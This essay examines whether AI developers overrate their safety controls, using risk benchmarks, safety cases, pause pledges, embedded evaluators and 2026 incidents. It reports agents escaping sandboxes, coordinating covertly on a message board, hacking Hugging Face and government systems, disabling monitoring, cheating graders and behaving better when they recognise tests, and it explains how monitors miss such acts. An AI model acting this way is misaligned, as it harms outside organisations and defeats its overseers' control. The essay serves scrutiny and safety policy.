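Other dangerous industries use numerical benchmarks for risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

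By comparison, even the low end of Amodei's range for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10%, would come to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over a century, which is ten times the benchmark for core damage. And core damage often hurts nobody. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979 without killing anyone. Amodei's figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't mean he would accept a risk this high from Anthropic's own models, but no regulator would license a reactor whose builder gave a similar estimate of its risk.

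A numerical risk estimate can also mislead. Nuclear engineers can base theirs on the known ways that pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable record, so a number they made up might be worthless. Outsiders can still check a stated number, as Feynman did when he showed that NASA managers had greatly underestimated the shuttle's risk of failure. It is much harder to prove a developer wrong if it promises only to keep the risk "low".

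### What a safety case would have to prove

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before continuing frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a new process that includes safety cases and a review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to release.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can make in a safety case. The first is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, which becomes less plausible as models improve. The second is that the developer's controls would stop the model from doing harm, which is true only if the sandboxes and monitors work. The third is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. To support this, the developer has to rule out that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Anthropic warns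 in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the AI may have manipulated the evidence.

A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low. Showing that the company had taken sensible precautions would not be enough. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that companies could make such a case if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, and he doesn't expect them to pause until they can.

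Some arithmetic suggests why it would be so difficult. Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk is one in 10,000. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the real risk is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The overall risk is then:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

This risk is about fifty times higher than the figure in the safety case, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. For the overall risk to be below one in 1,000, the reviewers would need to be more than 99% sure that the argument was right. People are rarely that reliable, even about something as familiar as the stock market, as the finance chiefs' forecasts showed.

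A weaker safety case can still be useful because writing one forces a developer to state its assumptions, and reviewers may find mistakes before the model does harm. But the developer also has to say how strong the argument must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that OpenAI's 2025 rules weren't "much of a commitment" because they didn't specify a level of assurance for the company's safeguards.

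### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version without this pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic says it dropped the pledge because the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused alone, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before it ever had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

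The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own measures match theirs.

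Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic's critics worry most about this situation, and by Amodei's account the race is already close. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations and remains free to do so, but every company was free to pause before safety frameworks existed.

Critics can answer that a company shouldn't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can give its rival a reason to stop too. Two months before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that if several companies measure their risk against their competitors', they could all gradually lower their standards. If OpenAI may relax its rules because of a careless rival, and Anthropic may go ahead because of OpenAI, the least careful company has a lot of influence over both.

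The change bears on overconfidence because it gives Anthropic a formal procedure for accepting a known risk, which the company would have little need for if it expected its safeguards to keep the danger negligible. If Anthropic thinks the danger from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of its rivals, it has to publish an analysis of the competition, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public. It also promises to admit when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

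Yudkowsky and Soares's accusation that Anthropic changes its commitments when it can't meet them has some support in the policy's history. On 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the standard, saying the threats didn't warrant it. In 2024, after finding that it had finished a set of tests three days past its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying the short deadline had pushed teams to run tests often instead of well. Both explanations are reasonable, as were many of the arguments for changing the shuttle's criteria.

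Anthropic now says it will try not to weaken its published safety goals just because it can't achieve them, which is a sensible answer to this criticism if the company follows through. Things other than a written pledge can also make a company stop. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay nine months after dropping the pledge, and OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, though, the company chose when to stop and can choose when to start again.

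### Safeguards on models the public can't use

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. At a briefing in September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, argued that companies often run these models without the safeguards they apply to the public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he didn't name one. Chan added that published test results may not represent how companies actually use their models.

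OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged testing models without some of their safeguards. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. There can be a good reason to test this way, since safeguards may hide some of what a model can do. But a developer that turns some safeguards off has to be very sure that its other protections will work.

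OpenAI has since changed its practice and now trains frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its systems to find weaknesses, and it monitors all internal use of models with tools. Constantin reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which makes it a more convincing sign of concern than a statement would be. These measures suggest that OpenAI had been relying too heavily on its sandboxes, and it now writes that it shouldn't depend on them alone.

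Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models. If Anthropic decides that one poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in its published analyses, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days. But it can use the model in the meantime, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can check little of this unless a company gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between what a company knows about its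 systems and what evaluators know.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

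OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work |
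| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own six-week visit. Both organizations can see things that outsiders normally can't, and Apollo will examine unreleased models and earlier versions saved during training.

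But the assessors' access isn't what most people would understand by the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

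The publication rules could also hide important evidence. Apollo can report what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

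Apollo can at least tell readers when a restriction has limited its work, which is a valuable right. Under a separate, earlier agreement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment of the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, so readers knew that they couldn't check METR's reasoning.

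Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in those companies. OpenAI's rules include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which may ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will end up applying for jobs there. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

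Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, and its regulator can order it to change what it is doing. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell the public but can't stop the company from using the model.

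## What the safety failures of 2026 show

Until July 2026, OpenAI relied on sandboxes to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another during cybersecurity tests. It had tested these sandboxes and expected them to work. Then about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face from inside one of the tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed their own incidents, so people can compare what developers expected of their safeguards with what happened.

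### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal software service. OpenAI had not given these agents any way to communicate. By the end of the month, at least one agent had reached the internet.

An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May, but the people who dealt with the next problem didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

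The tests asked agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran them with some of its usual safeguards switched off. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Much of this work was pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

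Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of the others refused. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the group's actions were "clearly unethical".

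Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. Its staff linked the alert to the breach the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

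OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had studied the attack for a month and used what it learned to improve the monitors for its investigation.

The warning in late May is more troubling, since it came more than seven weeks before the alert that led to a full response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the outside investigation didn't cover the earlier period, which would reveal most about whether OpenAI had been overconfident. The public has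 mainly OpenAI's own account of that period, though the account is unflattering to the company.

### What the companies found when they looked back

After the attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of records to find out what else its agents had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by 26 September. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked ideal restrictions.

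One of these cases involved Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's portal for Medicare statistics and accessed files that weren't public. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he had told Altman that the company took "way too long".

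The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell anyone. If it noticed on day 80, its monitoring was poor. If it noticed on day 10, its monitoring was much better, but it waited over two months to tell a government. Only slow detection would suggest that OpenAI had overrated its control.

Outsiders found some of the other incidents. Transluce, one of the research groups that later sent assessors to OpenAI, discovered that what appeared to be OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed this and said that its agents had also meddled with Department of Commerce and Securities and Exchange Commission sites, but that none of these incidents was a breach. It also disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.

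The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, so it reported the problem quickly once it looked. But for about three months, it had apparently assumed that its test environments were closed off from the internet.

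Meta has also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* lists Google among the companies that disclosed similar incidents. These cases make it harder to blame the whole problem on one careless team at OpenAI.

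### The pauses, and what has resumed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal model that had led the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on new models intended for release and moved staff to safety work. When training restarted, OpenAI required monitors on all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

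On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutoff failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. If OpenAI classed this alert among its most severe, its staff missed the 30-minute target for such alerts by about two hours.

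OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, apart from work on the safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, along with a flaw its agents had found in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on.

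OpenAI says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but agents might still find a difficult one. The agents in July worked for days and combined several previously unknown weaknesses, so OpenAI needs protection against difficult routes too.

METR and Redwood had found more weaknesses inside OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also cited OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated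 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic took similar steps. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it also announced a six-week delay to a new model.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. The release date of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is uncertain, though OpenAI hasn't said that any delay is connected with the incidents, according to Inc. Russia. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model and from its mistakes, but it does less to address the danger that appeared in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

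| Incident | What the developer had relied on | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | A tested sandbox, without monitors reading the agents' reasoning | 8 days from attack to OpenAI's alert | Monitors became compulsory; OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly |
| Australian portal | Existing limits on agents' internet use | 84 days from breach to notification | OpenAI reviewed past activity and notified others affected |
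| Anthropic's three breaches | Test environments that it thought were closed | About three months from the first breach to disclosure | Anthropic halted some tests and paused some training |
| OpenAI's September training run | An automatic stop | 15 minutes to the alert, then over two and a half hours to stop the run | An 11-day pause; OpenAI cut off live internet access during training |

### How many runs went well?

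The largest count of incidents is also the hardest to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The count, which came from unnamed sources, included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some cases came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most had caused no known harm. The total is therefore not a count of escapes, still less of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

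The sources also said that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. That range is too vague to show how often runs go wrong. As a hypothetical example, 20,000 incidents would mean that 5% of runs went wrong if there were 400,000 runs, but only 0.1% if there were 20 million.

Anthropic does publish some rates. In its document on Claude Opus 5.5, it reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed the test so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. The rate is useful for comparing models on that test, but it is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary work.

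The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and says the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested California's claim.

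The right denominator depends on the safeguard, whichever count one uses. Agent misbehavior should be measured against the number of comparable runs, and sandbox failures against the number of separate setups. The 700 agents that joined the attack depended on weaknesses in the same shared service, so they are closer to one failed setup than to 700. Monitor failures should be measured against the number of harmful actions that took place, including those the monitors missed.

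The last number is especially hard to get. OpenAI ran the July tests without its main monitors, so nobody was counting at the time. The records also may not be fully reliable, because noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were not genuine. Further searching can therefore uncover more incidents even if agents are behaving no worse than before.

People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the Homeland Security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence had caused them. The evidence pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

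OpenAI has released one encouraging comparison. In a test it built after the attack, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. If agents without this protection did so in 10% of runs (another invented number), agents with it would do so in under 0.1%. That could still mean almost 100 compromises in 100,000 runs.

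Even with a complete set of rates, we would need a forecast to compare them with. OpenAI hasn't published one for its sandboxes, and the closest thing may be an assurance described in Bonta's lawsuit. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI did say this about the tests in July, it was wrong, because by its own account some of its best monitors weren't running.

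### Evidence of overrated control

Not knowing the failure rate matters less for some failures than for others. We can't say how often OpenAI's sandboxes hold, but it ran a dangerous test without monitors it already had. It was far too sure of the sandbox, unless it thought an escape would do little damage. OpenAI now calls the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control. Anthropic also ran its tests without its usual monitoring, and took months to discover that its models had escaped.

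OpenAI's decisions to restart are stronger evidence of overconfidence than its original mistake. In July it repaired the service and resumed testing, and agents were back online almost immediately. In August it strengthened its security and resumed training, and within weeks an agent got past a restriction and the automatic stop failed. Each time, the company knew something had gone wrong and judged that it had done enough to continue.

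The July restart is partly excusable because the people in charge of the repair didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. But that means they were confident about a system they hadn't investigated thoroughly. Finding out what colleagues know is part of controlling a danger, as NASA's managers learned.

OpenAI also seems to have overestimated how well it was training its models. It had put considerable effort into catching models that cheat to earn a higher score. It later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had then rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. The evidence was in OpenAI's records before July, but the company found it only when it investigated the cause of the attack.

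OpenAI said in response to California's lawsuit that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair point in OpenAI's defence, but it weakens the argument that developers in general have the risk under control.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards they needed, and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that his office says OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them. If he can prove this, OpenAI accepted a risk it understood, which isn't really overconfidence.

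The published record suggests that OpenAI knowingly accepted a risk but greatly underestimated it. The company chose to reduce its safeguards, so it must have accepted some risk. But it is hard to believe that it expected its agents to spend days attacking another company and then take over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Evidence that correction is working

A developer could have been overconfident in July and still be good at learning from its mistakes. People with a more hopeful view usually start with how little harm the incidents did. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that one of the employees who investigated the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

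OpenAI can't take much credit for the limited harm. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them. If they had tried to do something more destructive, or had attacked a company with weaker defences, OpenAI's alert would still have come six days after the main attack ended. The limited harm is good evidence about what these agents were trying to do, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have stopped them.

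The disclosures are better evidence that the companies are trying to learn. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and let METR and Redwood publish a 91-page one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what its report notes. Critics know about the missed warning in May because OpenAI disclosed it, which a company that only wanted to look competent would not have done.

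Still, the companies didn't disclose everything promptly. Digital Trends notes that most of the incidents became public weeks or months after someone first reported them. Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and said the company was trying to balance openness with understanding what had happened and working with those affected. A careful review of 50 petabytes of records takes time, but an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to know straight away, even if the details are incomplete.

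OpenAI did get much better at detecting incidents. It took eight days to detect its agents' attack in July, but only 15 minutes to detect the escape in September. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI was monitoring the September run and hadn't used the same monitors in July. But this is the kind of correction one would hope for. OpenAI identified a missing safeguard and added it, and it worked the next time it was needed. The correction was incomplete, because the next safeguard, the automatic stop, then failed, but OpenAI learned about this second fault without anyone getting hurt.

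Both companies also gave up weeks of training, and OpenAI said its response in August delayed its frontier research at significant cost. It is hard to explain why they would accept these losses if their warnings were only for show. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and Amodei says the leading companies are a few months apart. OpenAI could pause that long without losing its place, so we don't know what it would do if safety required a much longer pause.

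Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, according to Mills, because it involved an unusual test and an unreleased model. They expect better controls to make future incidents less severe. Security researchers told her that simple fixes would help prevent parts of what happened. Other AI executives and safety researchers are less hopeful, because a developer has to anticipate every way around a restriction to stop a persistent agent from getting past it.

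So far, the hopeful view is right about severity, since Altman has said that the Hugging Face attack is still the worst incident OpenAI has found. But agents had already broken into the Australian portal in June, and the September escape happened during training, not a cybersecurity test. It is therefore hard to attribute all the incidents to one strange experiment, even if that experiment made the damage worse.

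OpenAI could make its progress much easier to judge by publishing a forecast before it restarts training. It might say that it expects agents to get past a sandbox in no more than two of the next 10,000 monitored runs, and that it expects staff to stop each of those runs within 30 minutes. METR has asked developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If OpenAI also told those researchers how many runs were uneventful, they could compare its forecast with the results.

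## Whether small failures can teach developers to prevent large ones

Developers and their strongest critics both expect today's AI systems to fail in small ways, but they disagree about whether fixing those failures prepares developers for a system that could overpower them. Iterative deployment depends on the fixes providing that preparation, while Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will learn too little before their first attempt at such a system. Commercial aviation is probably the best example of an industry that learned safety from its failures, so it helps to know why it succeeded.

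### Why aviation could learn from crashes

Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. For flights between 2018 and 2022, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million. The risk fell about 39-fold, halving roughly every nine years. Better engines and navigation helped, and so did investigating why each aircraft crashed.

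In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba. Engineers didn't know why, so they guarded against the causes they could think of, especially fire, and the Comets went back into service in March. Sixteen days later another one broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, which aircraft designers have taken much more seriously since. The first repair failed because nobody had found the real fault. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests in July 2026.

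The Comet tank test worked because metal fatigue is a recurring fault that engineers could reproduce and then prevent. Some AI faults recur too. Models from several developers have escaped poorly secured test environments, and models keep learning to cheat the programs that grade them. The Comet investigators had to recover wreckage from the seabed, but AI developers have the advantage of being able to copy the model that failed and run it again thousands of times.

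Aviation could also survive its failures. After its deadliest accident killed 583 people at Tenerife in 1977, airlines changed how crews work together and how pilots and controllers talk to each other. Humanity has survived every AI incident so far and will probably survive most future ones, but no one could investigate an accident that killed everyone.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It is separate from both the airlines and the agency that regulates them, and it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, so people can learn from flights that landed safely. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

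Aircraft designs also change slowly. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds versions of it, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of aircraft for decades. Even then, people can learn too slowly. The second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, because of the same flight-control system. Anthropic, by comparison, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone has to check whether a lesson from one model applies to the next.

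### What a clean test can prove

Developers don't have to wait for accidents, since they can test a model many times before using it. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs, but it would have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The developer would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

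The test makes failure rates above the bound implausible, but the true rate could be much lower, or even zero. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer would then need nearly 1,600 runs to support the same claim as 1,000 runs with no failures.

All of this applies only to the system the developer tested, used in the same way. If the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets it work with other agents, the old runs no longer support the bound unless there is a good reason to think the change doesn't matter. AI developers usually lack such a reason, whereas aircraft engineers often have one because they can calculate how a slightly longer wing will behave. A thousand clean runs by agents working alone would have been very little help in predicting what 1,200 agents would do with a message board.

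### Tests may be getting weaker

A clean test result is also less informative if the model recognised that it was being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised this rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run doesn't show that all training has this effect, but they also found that models behaved better when they recognised a test. Special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but they couldn't tell how much of this improvement came from better recognition of tests.

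Test recognition wouldn't matter much if it happened at random. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20.6% of tests. Then 794 of 1,000 clean runs would still be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.38%.

There is no reason to expect models to recognise all kinds of test equally often. A test in which a model could take over a data centre is probably easier to recognise than one in which it has to fix a spreadsheet. If a model recognised every test of the most dangerous behaviour, even a million runs without that behaviour would be no evidence of how it would act when the opportunity was real.

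Failures also become harder to count as chain-of-thought monitoring gets less reliable, as it has with GPT-6 Astra. In a hypothetical case, if agents' harmful actions rise from 100 to 150 while the share that monitors catch falls from 90% to 60%, the developer sees 90 both times and may conclude that nothing has changed. Researchers also often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, so if that reasoning becomes less informative, they may underestimate how often the model recognises a test.

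In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as those abilities improve.

### Using AI to repair AI

The best recent evidence in the developers' favor comes from AI systems that do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, covers ten known faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

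For each of ten faults, automated researchers proposed training data and methods, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable. The strongest methods significantly reduced all ten.

A model can improve on a benchmark without improving in general. The study therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't trained for, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in every case.

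Twenty-eight experienced human researchers worked on the same benchmarks for up to eight hours each, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because they had to submit one-shot methods. More surprisingly, the automated researchers did no better when they started from the humans' ideas, which suggests they may not need much human guidance for this sort of problem.

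A developer that can quickly reduce these faults makes the world safer, since a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon and a deceptive model would be much harder to control. But by design, the study covers faults that are already known and measurable. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a model will turn on its developers once it is strong enough to win. The transfer to larger models is encouraging, but a factor of 4.7 is a fairly small step, given that GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

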